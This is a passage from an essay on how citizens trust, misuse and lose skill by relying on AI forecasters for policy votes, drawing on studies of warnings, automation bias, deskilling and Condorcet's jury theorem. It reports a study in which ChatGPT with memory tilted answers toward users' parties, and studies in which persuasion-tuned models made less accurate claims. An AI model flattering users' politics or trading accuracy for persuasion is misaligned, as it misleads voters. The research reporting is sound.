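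Alexander hopes that people may be somewhat less suspicious of machine forecasters than of human ones. When a person gives a candidate an 11% chance of winning, people object that nobody could be so precise, but he expects them to accept the same figure from an AI because science fiction has taught them that machines think that way. The Rutgers figures suggest that any such advantage could disappear once people associate AI with one party.

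A chatbot can also make its answers more welcome by adapting them to the user. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (CITP Blog, 2026) describes a study in which 160 ChatGPT users in five American states asked the same questions from their own accounts just before the 2026 midterm elections, with the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations switched on and off. With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, mostly through what they emphasised. The effect is small and the analysis preliminary, and ChatGPT almost never told anyone how to vote. But two neighbours with different politics who ask about the congestion charge could get slightly different accounts of the evidence, each closer to what the reader already believes. Either can avoid this by switching memory off.

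### From hearing a warning to acting on it

A citizen can believe a warning and still do nothing. Researchers have learned why mostly by studying natural hazards such as floods, hurricanes and tornadoes, where people usually respond by taking shelter, leaving or protecting their house. *The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) brings together much of this research.

In this model, a person first has to receive the warning, pay attention to it and understand it. She then forms a view of the threat, what she could do about it, and the people involved, including whether the officials are competent and honest and whose job it is to protect her. These views shape how she judges whether the threat is real, whether she needs to protect herself, what her options are, which is best, and whether she has to act now. If she can't settle one of these questions, she looks for more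 information, often by asking neighbours or watching what they do. Even after deciding to act, she may be unable to because she has no car or nowhere to go.

Losses at each step add up. If there are five steps and 80% of the people who reach each one get past it, only 33% will act. An official who saw two thirds of a town do nothing after a flood warning might conclude that people don't trust the forecaster, even if most of them never heard the warning, or believed it but didn't know what to do.

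An AI forecaster mainly helps with the early questions of whether the threat is real and how large it is. If one publishes a 15% chance that the new houses by the river will flood, residents who never use such tools won't see the figure unless a newspaper or a neighbour passes it on. Those who see and believe it still need a causal forecast showing that drainage would help. Unlike someone fleeing a hurricane, they also can't act alone, because no resident can build the drainage herself. She can only vote, write to a councillor or turn up at a meeting, and 45.8% of the participants in the Collective Intelligence Project's survey felt that their opinion mattered little or not at all in the place where they most wanted a say. Lindell and Perry's model concerns people protecting themselves and their households, so it may not predict support for a public policy equally well.

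### False alarms

The best-known evidence that false alarms lead to more deaths comes from tornadoes. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 across areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings not followed by a tornado). In a statistical model that adjusted for other influences on casualties, such as tornado strength, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher where the ratio was one standard deviation higher.

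Simmons and Sutter's result is strong evidence that false alarms increase tornado casualties, but only suggestive evidence about why. The obvious explanation is that people who have sheltered for nothing several times stop sheltering, though they counted casualties and did not observe what people did. The areas with more false alarms could also have differed in some way that their model missed.

A forecaster that wants to reduce harm may therefore have to withhold some worthwhile warnings. Suppose 20 towns each face a 40% chance of flooding and another 100 towns each face a 15% chance. As before, drainage costs 10 and would prevent damage of 100, so it is worth building in all of them. If all 120 towns heed a warning, the first group saves an average total of 600 and the second saves 500. But about 97 of the 120 towns would have stayed dry anyway. If so many false alarms led half the towns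 in each group to ignore the warnings, the total saving would fall from 1,100 to 550. Warning only the 20 high-risk towns would have saved slightly more, 600, provided they all listened.

False alarms might damage trust in policy warnings even more than trust in tornado warnings. People can see afterwards whether a tornado warning was right, because sheltering doesn't stop the tornado. But if a city responds to a flood warning by improving its drainage, and this prevents the flood, the warning looks like a false alarm. Policy warnings can also be much rarer, which might limit the damage. People in parts of America may hear several tornado warnings a year, while a warning about a pension reform comes once in a generation, so few people will remember how the last one turned out. Nobody knows which difference matters more, because Simmons and Sutter's evidence concerns only tornadoes.

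People may also trust an AI forecaster less because of other systems' mistakes. Biswas and colleagues cite an experiment by Richardson and others in which people who had seen one algorithm perform badly became less willing to use unrelated algorithms. A citizen whose chatbot gave her the wrong election date might then dismiss a flood warning from an AI forecaster with an excellent record.

### Giving the probability with the warning

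The forecaster could tell all 120 towns their actual chance of flooding instead of choosing which ones to warn. People in towns at 15% would then know that they would probably stay dry, so a dry winter would give them less reason to stop listening.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested this idea in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night brought a large penalty. They saw a temperature forecast and a computer's recommendation, and the researchers varied how often the computer recommended salting on nights that did not freeze.

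Slightly lowering the rate of false alarms did not significantly change how often people followed the advice or how well they decided. Very high and very low rates both led to worse decisions. Telling people about the uncertainty, by adding the probability of freezing to the forecast, led them to follow the advice more often and make better decisions.

This is encouraging for AI forecasters, which already give probabilities. But the participants had many nights to learn what a probability meant, played for small stakes, and had no political opinions about the use of salt. A voter gets one forecast about one reform, and may get it from a headline that turns a 15% chance of flooding into "AI warns new homes could flood", which leaves out the probability that helped people in the experiment. Researchers could run the same test on policy warnings by giving people a series of simulated council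 decisions and comparing warnings with and without probabilities.

### Who pays for acting

Even if everyone believes a forecast, it will change only some votes. Suppose a nurse drives into the centre 220 days a year, so the congestion charge would cost her £2,200 a year. She used to think the charge would raise the chance of a real fall in traffic by 10 percentage points, but the AI forecaster convinces her that the figure is 40. Leaving aside other benefits, she should have supported the charge before only if a fall in traffic was worth more than £22,000 a year to her, and she should support it now only if a fall is worth more than £5,500. It is probably worth less than that to her, so she votes against the charge both times. A pensioner who walks everywhere would pay nothing and may support the charge both times.

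A person's vote for or against a policy does not show whether they believed the forecast about it. Forecasts should change the most votes among people for whom the policy's costs and benefits are nearly equal. People with a lot to lose from a policy also have more reason to look for faults in a forecast that favours it, while those who expect to gain have more reason to overlook them.

Warnings about policy often divide people in this way. Taxpayers across the city would fund the drainage, but only the households by the river would be flooded without it. A family on a hill can accept the 15% forecast and still prefer to spend the money on schools. A more accurate forecast wouldn't settle that disagreement, because it is about who should pay.

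Ministers and councillors also have to consider how they will be judged for following a forecast. Carl Shulman expected a politician who followed a trusted AI forecast to escape some of the blame if things went wrong. But Dietvorst and colleagues cite research in which people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from another person. That research, published in 2013, did not concern politicians, and opinion may have changed since. Still, a councillor who spends public money because an AI warned of floods, and then sees a dry winter, has to defend both the spending and the decision to rely on an AI.

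## Following wrong forecasts and losing the skill to notice

A citizen who has used an AI forecaster for a year without trouble is more likely to stop checking it than to ignore a good forecast out of distrust. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without using available evidence against it. It can lead people to act on a wrong output (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission).

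Suppose the AI forecaster gives traffic a 55% chance of falling by a tenth under the congestion charge, partly because of a tram line that the council has since cancelled. If the resident read about the cancellation last week but still relies on the 55% when she votes, she makes an error of commission. She also asks the forecaster every month what could go wrong in her neighbourhood, and it never mentions floods. If she has watched the river reach the top of its banks twice this winter and still does nothing, she makes an error of omission.

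In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave people a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right and some without. When the aid failed to point out an event, people using it were more likely to miss the event than people without it. Those with the aid also followed its wrong instructions when reliable instruments they could see contradicted them.

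Omissions are probably harder for a citizen to guard against than wrong answers, because she can check an answer she is given but has no reason to look for a danger missing from a list. An AI forecaster also mostly answers the questions people ask it, so a harm may be missing only because nobody asked about it.

Training people to use AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's suggestions, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning,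 compared with 84.9% for the others, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the adjusted gap on those cases was about 28 points.

Both groups had AI suggestions, so the trial doesn't show whether the physicians given flawed ones did worse than they would have done alone. But the physicians were working in their own field, and most citizens know far less about transport or pensions than a physician knows about disease.

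*Trust or Verify?*, a protocol for a trial of this kind, suggests several causes. Doctors are less vigilant when tired, and they may feel that the machine shares the responsibility, expect too much of the technology, or rely on it instead of thinking for themselves. The sense of shared responsibility could be a bigger problem for voters, who each cast one vote among thousands, than for doctors, who have met the patients they harm by accepting a wrong diagnosis.

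### Why a better forecaster's mistakes can be harder to catch

Suppose the resident needs ten minutes to check the facts behind a forecast, and checking always reveals any mistake. If the forecaster makes a mistake in one forecast out of five, she finds one for every 50 minutes of checking on average, but if it makes a mistake in only one out of fifty, finding each one takes more than eight hours. It would be reasonable for her to check the more accurate forecaster less.

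A citizen who switches to a better forecaster could still end up with more uncorrected mistakes if she stops checking. If a poor forecaster makes 20 mistakes in 100 forecasts and she catches 16, four remain. If the better one makes only five but she no longer checks, all five remain. The many hours she saves may be worth one extra mistake, but the better forecaster has not made her beliefs more accurate.

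People also overlook things they rarely find. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search cluttered images for particular objects, as airport screeners do. The searchers missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. Reading a forecast is a different task, but a citizen who found nothing wrong in the last 50 forecasts she read may likewise read the next one less carefully.

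The remaining mistakes are also likely to be in unusual cases. Developers find and fix common mistakes first, because those show up in tests, and a language model has less to learn from when a policy is new. If a city becomes the first to charge vehicles by weight, neither the AI nor the resident has much experience to draw on. Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Operators have to take over when something unusual goes wrong, but they have had little practice because the machines do the routine work.

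### What happens when people and AI forecast together

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an AI assistant makes ordinary people better forecasters. In November 2023, 991 people forecast six quantities, such as the number of commercial flights operating worldwide on 31 December. Some had an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo and instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Others had the same model instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. A control group had a weaker chatbot that gave no forecasts.

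People's average error was 24% smaller than the control group's when they used the careful assistant and 28% smaller when they used the overconfident one. The difference between the two assistants could easily be due to chance. Yet the overconfident assistant was a poor forecaster. When the researchers asked it directly how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean that December, its answer was more than five times too high.

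One question about the Bitcoin network's computing power accounts for much of this odd result. Many participants seem to have misunderstood it, and the overconfident assistant happened to push them towards much larger numbers, which were closer to the truth. Without that question, the careful assistant reduced errors by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%. The researchers excluded the question only after seeing the data, so these figures are less certain than the first pair.

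Even then, bad advice helped, and Schoenegger and colleagues suggest this was because discussing numbers with the assistant made people think harder. Another explanation is that most people have no idea how many flights operate in a day, so the overconfident assistant's figure, though 46% too high, would greatly help someone who would otherwise have been wrong by a factor of ten. On that question, the average error of the people who used that assistant was less than a tenth of the control group's. A citizen who knows nothing about a subject can therefore gain from an adviser with obvious faults, but she should not expect the same gain on a subject she knows well.

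The experiment had no group without AI and didn't test whether people improved on the assistant's own forecasts. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) looked at what human judgement adds to an AI's. They asked language models, 346 managers and three investors with MBA training which of 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. All of them worked from the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words, while the fundraising was still going on.

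The researchers compared each predicted ranking with the final one, using a correlation on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Ranking | Correlation with the actual result |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini combined | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and the best investor combined | 0.67 |
| The best investor | 0.45 |
| The managers combined | 0.19 |

Adding the best investor's judgement to the best model's made the ranking worse, lowering its score from 0.74 to 0.67. Csaszar and colleagues call this an "augmentation trap", in which people who review a machine's superior forecasts reintroduce errors. But the study covered only 30 projects, so the drop could be due to chance. The researchers also used a formula to combine the two rankings afterwards, so the investor never saw the model's answer and could not correct it or learn from it.

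Some simple algebra shows why merging can hurt. Let s be the better forecaster's typical error, r × s the worse one's, and c the correlation between their errors. If neither tends to err in one direction, the average of their forecasts has a mean squared error of s²(1 + r² + 2cr)/4. That is smaller than the better forecaster's own s² only when

r² + 2cr < 3.

If two forecasters' errors are uncorrelated, averaging their forecasts beats using the better one alone as long as the worse forecaster's typical error is less than about 1.7 times the better one's. If the correlation is 0.5, the limit falls to 1.3. Byun and Wilder found that people and language models tend to err in the same direction, so a citizen who is much less accurate than an AI will usually do worse by averaging her forecast with the AI's than by using the AI's alone. She could gain by giving her own forecast a small weight,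 but she would have to know how small.

Studies in which people did see the AI's answer had similar results. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* that giving physicians a language model did not significantly improve their diagnoses, although the model alone scored higher than physicians with or without it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reviewed 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better performer, human or AI, did alone. Working together tended to improve on the better performer's results when that was the human and worsen them when it was the AI.

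People can still add something to algorithms' forecasts. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, ran prediction markets on whether 30 published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. In every field except marketing and education, markets where people traded alongside algorithms did at least as well as markets of algorithms alone. The human traders had a background in the field and could read the whole paper, while the algorithms used 41 features of it, such as its statistics and where it was published. These algorithms were also much simpler than the language models in the Kickstarter study, where people had no information that the models lacked.

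### What a human in the loop is for

Governments and companies often promise to "keep a human in the loop", meaning that a person will review a machine's output before anyone acts on it. The phrase covers several different jobs, and the evidence for giving them to a person is much stronger for some than for others.

A reviewer who adjusts each forecast towards what feels right will probably make a good forecaster's predictions less accurate. Overriding a yes/no answer helps only when the forecaster is more likely to be wrong than right, and a general feeling that 55% sounds high doesn't show that.

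She helps more when she gives the AI facts it can use in a new forecast, such as the planned closure of the ring road. Csaszar and colleagues likewise think people may contribute most before the forecast, by choosing the question and gathering information, and after it, by acting on the answer.

The time horizon might matter too. Chakravorti and colleagues describe a large field experiment on retail demand in which automated forecasts did best when demand was very uncertain and the horizon was short, while human adjustments improved accuracy in stable markets over longer periods. Policies usually have long horizons, which might favour human adjustments, but a new tax or benefit can also make conditions less stable, so it's unclear from this experiment whether adjusted or automated forecasts would do better.

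A reviewer can also be worth having even if she doesn't make the forecast more accurate. Somebody has to decide whether a fall in traffic is worth £10 a day, and voters need somebody they can remove from office if the decision turns out badly. Those are good reasons to leave policy decisions to elected politicians, but they don't justify letting a minister change the forecast.

### Wrong advice that reads like good advice

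Reviewers can't correct mistakes they don't notice. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had a language model answer 150 patient questions that doctors had answered on an online health forum. Four physicians rated 56% of the model's answers highly accurate and the other 44% less accurate. In three experiments, 300 people without medical training then read some of the AI's answers and some of the doctors'.

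When asked whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer, people were right about half the time, no better than chance, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. In the second experiment, where nobody knew the source, people rated the AI's low-accuracy answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers. They also said they would be quite likely to follow these low-accuracy answers, including advice that could have harmed them.

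The participants couldn't tell good advice from bad. They had no contrary evidence to ignore, so this isn't automation bias in the strict sense. A citizen reading about a pension reform is often in the same position.

Several features of the study limit how far its results apply. Hedrih (2025), in *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice*, reports that the model was GPT-3, which is very old by AI standards, and that the doctors were answering on a forum where doctors tend to be volunteers, so they may not have given their best answers. Participants only said what they would do, since they had no illness to treat, and they could not ask a second doctor.

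Policy differs from medicine in ways that could make people more or less careful. Opponents of a policy have a reason to look for mistakes in a forecast that favours it, and newspapers may publish what they find, while nobody checks one patient's medical advice this way. But a voter who follows a wrong forecast about pensions may wait 20 years to see that it was wrong, whereas a patient who takes the wrong medicine may feel worse within days.

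### Why being convinced is poor evidence

If the resident finds an AI's case for the congestion charge convincing, she may take that as a sign that the case is sound. It is a good sign only if the AI would have convinced her less often when it was wrong. Suppose an AI convinces 60% of people when it argues for a true claim and 50% when it argues for a false one. Someone who thought a claim was 50% likely before the AI convinced her of it should now think it only about 55% likely.

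AI systems have become very good at convincing people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 typed conversations. In the first of four studies, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talked to a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Some of the human persuaders were elite debaters, including four world champions. They had chosen the issues they expected to argue best and had done about eight hours of paid research.

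The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points and the AI systems by about 13, compared with a chat unrelated to politics. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to the various groups of humans. In the last study, the AI raised more than three times as much real money for the charity Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

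The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from the amount of information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write replies of human length at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had since practised against it. The gap might be smaller in face-to-face debates, because people can speak faster than they type.

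An argument that makes more factual claims is not necessarily more accurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as it could. On average, each additional checkable claim was associated with an extra 0.3 points of persuasion.

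The researchers then examined more than 466,000 of the models' claims and found that training methods and instructions that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still kept 36% to 42% of the original change in opinion, so a conversation in April could influence a vote in May.

These models were told to persuade. An AI forecaster that a citizen consults normally has no such instructions, so its claims may well be more accurate. But a campaign could build a chatbot on the same model and tell it to win votes, and the citizen couldn't reliably tell the two apart by how convinced she felt. Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs, and others in which it persuaded people to reject them.

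An AI forecaster's written reasoning may not support its figure, and Xu and colleagues point out that such a mismatch is especially hard to notice in forecasting because nobody knows the outcome yet. A citizen with ten minutes would do better to pick two or three of the factual claims at random and look them up than to reread the whole argument to judge whether it sounds right.

### How people lose a skill, or never learn it

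A citizen who leaves her forecasting to an AI may become worse at noticing its mistakes. Some of the best-known evidence that AI can have this effect comes from medicine. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find polyps during colonoscopies. After its introduction, the doctors used the AI on some days and not on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

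Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, however, and other things changed at the same time. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, about 74% more than in the first, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before, which may mean that the patients or the working conditions had changed too. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill learned over many years. Perhaps the doctors had just got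 used to the AI pointing out polyps, in which case they might recover quickly without it.

In *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues report a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Turkey. The students practised mathematics over four sessions. Some had only their books and notes, some had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and some had a version that gave hints prepared with teachers' help instead of full answers. All then took an exam without AI.

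Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the book group in practice but 17% lower in the exam. Those with the hint-giving version scored 127% higher in practice and about the same as the book group in the exam. The students who used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less. This matters because citizens who don't notice their judgement getting worse won't do anything about it.

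The experiment covered one subject in one school, and each exam came soon after practice, so it can't show what happens over years. It also measured failure to learn a skill, whereas the Polish study tested for the loss of an existing one. The students may be the better comparison for most citizens, who have never tracked the accuracy of their political forecasts and so have little proven skill to lose. Someone who first votes at 18 and asks an AI about every policy might never learn to estimate how large a policy's effect could plausibly be.

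Some parts of a skill fade more than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand quite well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handled, such as tracking their position and recognising when an instrument had failed. Judging a forecast is much more like those tasks than like moving the controls.

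Political judgement is a different task from finding polyps, doing mathematics or flying, and direct evidence about it is hard to find. To gather some, researchers could have one group of citizens forecast with an AI for six months and another group forecast without one, then take the AI away and score both groups. They could also give both groups some AI forecasts with planted mistakes and count how many each group catches.

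### Skills people can afford to lose

Someone might argue that citizens can safely lose the skill of forecasting a policy's effects. Most people can no longer navigate by the stars or work out a square root on paper, and few are worse off for it. If AI forecasters are better than citizens will ever be, citizens could spend their time on something else, such as deciding what they want a policy to achieve.

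The reply is persuasive where a tool's mistakes are obvious or somebody else reliably catches them. A driver whose satnav sends her to the wrong town will find out when she arrives. Makers test calculators thoroughly, everyone who enters the same sum should get the same answer, and no company gains if the answer is slightly too high. A person who has lost the skill is still quite safe in those conditions.

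Forecasts of a policy's effects meet these conditions poorly. Mistakes may take years to show, if they ever do. A developer or a government may gain from a biased answer, and different systems can disagree. Unlike a driver typing an address into a satnav, the citizen also needs some of the skill that the tool replaces, because she has to turn "will it work?" into a question with a definite answer and notice when the reply is about something else.

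A citizen can give up some parts of forecasting more safely than others. She loses little by letting a machine collect base rates from 40 cities, which is slow work that it does well. But she can quickly learn what a base rate is and to ask for one when the AI's answer leaves it out, which helps her catch mistakes. The journalists, officials and auditors whom other people rely on to check forecasts have a much stronger reason to keep their forecasting skills.

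### What a citizen can do about it

The simplest remedy is for citizens to make their own forecast before they look at the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several versions of this idea on 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Some participants had to decide before they saw an AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These participants followed fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions than people who were given the suggestion with an explanation. But they disliked the designs that helped most, and people who enjoy thinking hard benefited more than others. The citizens who most need such a remedy may therefore benefit least from it, unless chatbot makers build it in.

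She can use her written estimate to find out why the AI's differs, without having to stick to hers or average the two. If she wrote 25% and the AI forecasts 55%, its forecast may draw on how similar charges worked elsewhere, or it may not account for the cancellation of the tram line. She can then ask the AI about the fact that explains the difference.

A warning beside a doubtful answer may also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, which was wrong in three of them. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a red, amber or green rating based on the judgement of three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

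Because the physicians got both pieces of information together, the trial can't show which one helped. The lights will probably also work less well for policy forecasts, because other models may share the forecasting model's mistaken assumptions about, say, a new tax. In a medical case, they can often detect a deliberate error because the correct diagnosis is in the textbooks.

Some experimental evidence supports reading the case for each side. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had people answer questions about a story they could not see. When two language models argued for opposite answers and could quote from the story, people chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. They also did better than people who heard from only one model, which might be arguing for the wrong answer.

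A resident could copy this by asking one AI for the best case that the charge will cut traffic and another for the best case that it won't. Her task would be harder than that of the people in the experiment, who knew that one answer was right and could see which quotations were genuine. When the evidence strongly favours one side, reading two equally long cases could also make her less accurate, by pulling a well-founded estimate of 95% down towards 50%. She should therefore use the two cases to find facts to check, rather than count the arguments on each side.

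Practising without assistance is the most direct way to keep a skill, and even brief training can improve forecasting. Chang and colleagues report in *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016) that less than an hour of training in probability and common biases made people's forecasts 6% to 11% more accurate over four years of a geopolitical tournament. People who let the skill lapse could therefore probably recover some of it quickly.

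A citizen could forecast a few events each month without AI, such as whether a bill will pass or inflation will fall, and score herself and an AI on the same questions. She would learn how often events she considers 70% likely happen, and perhaps find a subject on which she has knowledge the AI lacks. But forecasting events that resolve within months would give her little practice in judging a policy's effects. For that, she could read the plan for a local policy trial, guess the policy's effect before the results come out, and then see how far off she was.

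## What widespread reliance does to voting and public debate

When many residents follow the same AI forecaster, its mistakes can decide an election. Whether their reliance harms the city depends partly on how well they would have voted without the forecaster.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet published the best-known argument that large groups make good decisions. Suppose three voters choose independently between two options, one of which is correct, and each has a two-thirds chance of picking it. The chance that all three are right is 8/27. Exactly two can be right in three ways, each with a chance of 4/27, for a total of 12/27. The majority is therefore right with probability 20/27, or about 74%, compared with 67% for any one voter.

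For an odd number of voters n, each right with probability p, the general formula is

If each of n voters (n odd) is independently right with probability p, the probability that the majority is right is Σ C(n, h) × p^h × (1 − p)^(n − h), where h is the number of voters who are right and the sum runs from h = (n + 1)/2 to n.

Here h is the number of voters who are right, and C(n, h) is the number of ways to choose them. Condorcet's jury theorem says that if p is even slightly above one half, the result rises towards 100% as the group grows. Estlund (1994), in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, gives the example of 10,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time. Their majority is right 98% of the time.

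The theorem also requires the voters to be independent, which means that learning that one voter is right doesn't change the chance that another is. Independent voters make their mistakes on different occasions, so the mistakes mostly cancel out, which doesn't happen when voters all copy the same source and are wrong together.

### What happens when some voters copy an adviser

Suppose 1,001 residents vote on whether the charge will cut traffic by a tenth. If they vote independently and each is right 55% of the time, the majority is right over 99.9% of the time. Now suppose some of them copy an AI adviser that is right 80% of the time, while the rest vote as before. The table also shows the result if the residents who don't copy are right only 48% of the time.

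| Residents who copy the adviser | Majority right, if the others are right 55% of the time | Majority right, if the others are right 48% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | over 99.9% | 10% |
| 50 | 99% | 52% |
| 100 | 87% | 79% |
| 200 | 80% | 80% |

In the middle column, the adviser makes the majority less accurate, even though each resident who copies it becomes more accurate. With 200 copiers, the average resident's accuracy rises from 55% to 60%, while the majority's accuracy falls from over 99.9% to 80%. When the adviser is wrong, the 501 correct votes needed for a majority must all come from the 801 residents who don't copy it, and on average only 441 of them vote correctly. With 50 copiers, an average of 523 of the other 951 residents vote correctly, which is usually enough to outvote the adviser's mistake. Once there are more than about 91 copiers, or 9% of the electorate, the other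 residents are more likely than not to fail to outvote it.

When 200 residents copy the adviser, its choice wins practically every vote. Four fifths of the residents ignore it, but their votes are split closely enough that a bloc of 200 decides the result.

A better adviser can do more damage than a worse one because people have more reason to follow it. For example, the majority is right 90% of the time if 200 people copy an adviser that is right 90% of the time, but 99% of the time if only 50 people copy one that is right 80% of the time. *Are good leaders truly good?* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion, that the jury theorem can fail precisely because an opinion leader is reliable.

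The right-hand column shows the opposite case, in which each voter is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. Adding voters then makes the majority less likely to be right, and with 1,001 voters it is right only about 10% of the time. A hundred copiers raise that figure to 79%.

### Following an adviser without copying it

Estlund argues that voters can follow an opinion leader and still be independent in the way Condorcet's jury theorem requires. Two readers might each agree with New York Times editorials seven times out of ten. The first is no more likely to disagree when the paper is wrong than when it is right. The second has noticed where the paper tends to err and disagrees mostly when it is wrong. Estlund calls the first reader's habit blind deference, and shows that voters who blindly defer to a fallible leader more than half the time lose their independence, while those who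 disagree mostly when the leader is wrong may keep it.

In his example, the leader is right 80% of the time and two voters each agree with the leader 60% of the time. Following the leader selectively raises each voter's accuracy from 55% to 60% without turning the two into a voting bloc. If one of them is right, the chance that the other is right is still exactly 60%.

Estlund's example doesn't extend to a whole city. Each of his voters is right 62.5% of the time when the leader is right and 50% of the time when the leader is wrong. Among n such voters, the leader's influence alone gives the number of correct votes a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.125n)², or 0.0025n². If the voters were independent, the total variance would be 0.6 × 0.4 × n, or 0.24n. The variance due to the leader can't exceed the total, so n can't be more than 96. In an electorate of thousands, if a common adviser noticeably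 influences every voter, their votes can't be fully independent of one another.

Estlund's distinction between blind and selective deference still matters, because a large electorate can tolerate some dependence on an adviser as long as more than half the voters are right even when the adviser is wrong. Suppose 1,001 residents are each right 62.5% of the time when the adviser is right and 54% of the time when it is wrong, and their judgments are otherwise independent. The majority is then right about 99.9% of the time. If each resident is right only 50% of the time when the adviser is wrong, as in Estlund's example, the majority is right only 90% of the time.

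Selective deference therefore protects an election if most people can resist the adviser's mistakes. The experiments on automation bias suggest that even physicians find this hard in their own field.

### Which case real electorates resemble

Real voters have never been independent, so neither column describes a real electorate. People read the same newspapers, hear the same speeches and use the same concepts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. Even with a secret ballot, which stops one vote from influencing another, one misleading report can influence thousands of votes. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) say that real voters "notoriously" violate the independence assumption. The two prove a more modest theorem, in which large crowds make mistakes but still do better than small groups.

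The more modest theorem starts from the fact that people judge some questions well and others badly. Suppose the public evidence is helpful on 70% of questions, where each voter is right 60% of the time, and misleading on the other 30%, where each is right 40% of the time. In a large electorate, the majority is nearly always right on the first group and nearly always wrong on the second, so it is right only about 70% of the time. Under Condorcet's assumptions it would be right almost always, because the average voter is right 54% of the time. Adding voters can't improve on 70%, because they would all read the same misleading evidence.

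An AI adviser could help such an electorate. If the adviser is right 80% of the time on both kinds of question and 200 of 1,001 residents copy it, the majority's accuracy rises from 70% to 79%. But if the adviser learned from the same misleading evidence and is wrong on exactly the same questions as the public, the majority's accuracy stays at 70%, and the residents who copy it will be more confident in their errors.

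Nobody has measured how often voters are right about the effects of policies. If 1,001 independent voters are each right about 51.3% of the time, their majority is as accurate as the 80% adviser. The city would do better to follow the adviser if voters are less accurate than that, and to ignore it if they are more accurate. A survey could hardly be precise enough to show with confidence which is the case, and the answer would probably change with the subject.

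By October 2025, many language models were already more accurate on ForecastBench than the median forecast of ordinary people, which suggests that the public's collective judgment about events is not close to infallible. An electorate therefore probably has something to gain from the best AI forecasters on short-term events. It is much harder to say whether this is true for the effects of policies, because both the public and AI are largely untested at predicting them.

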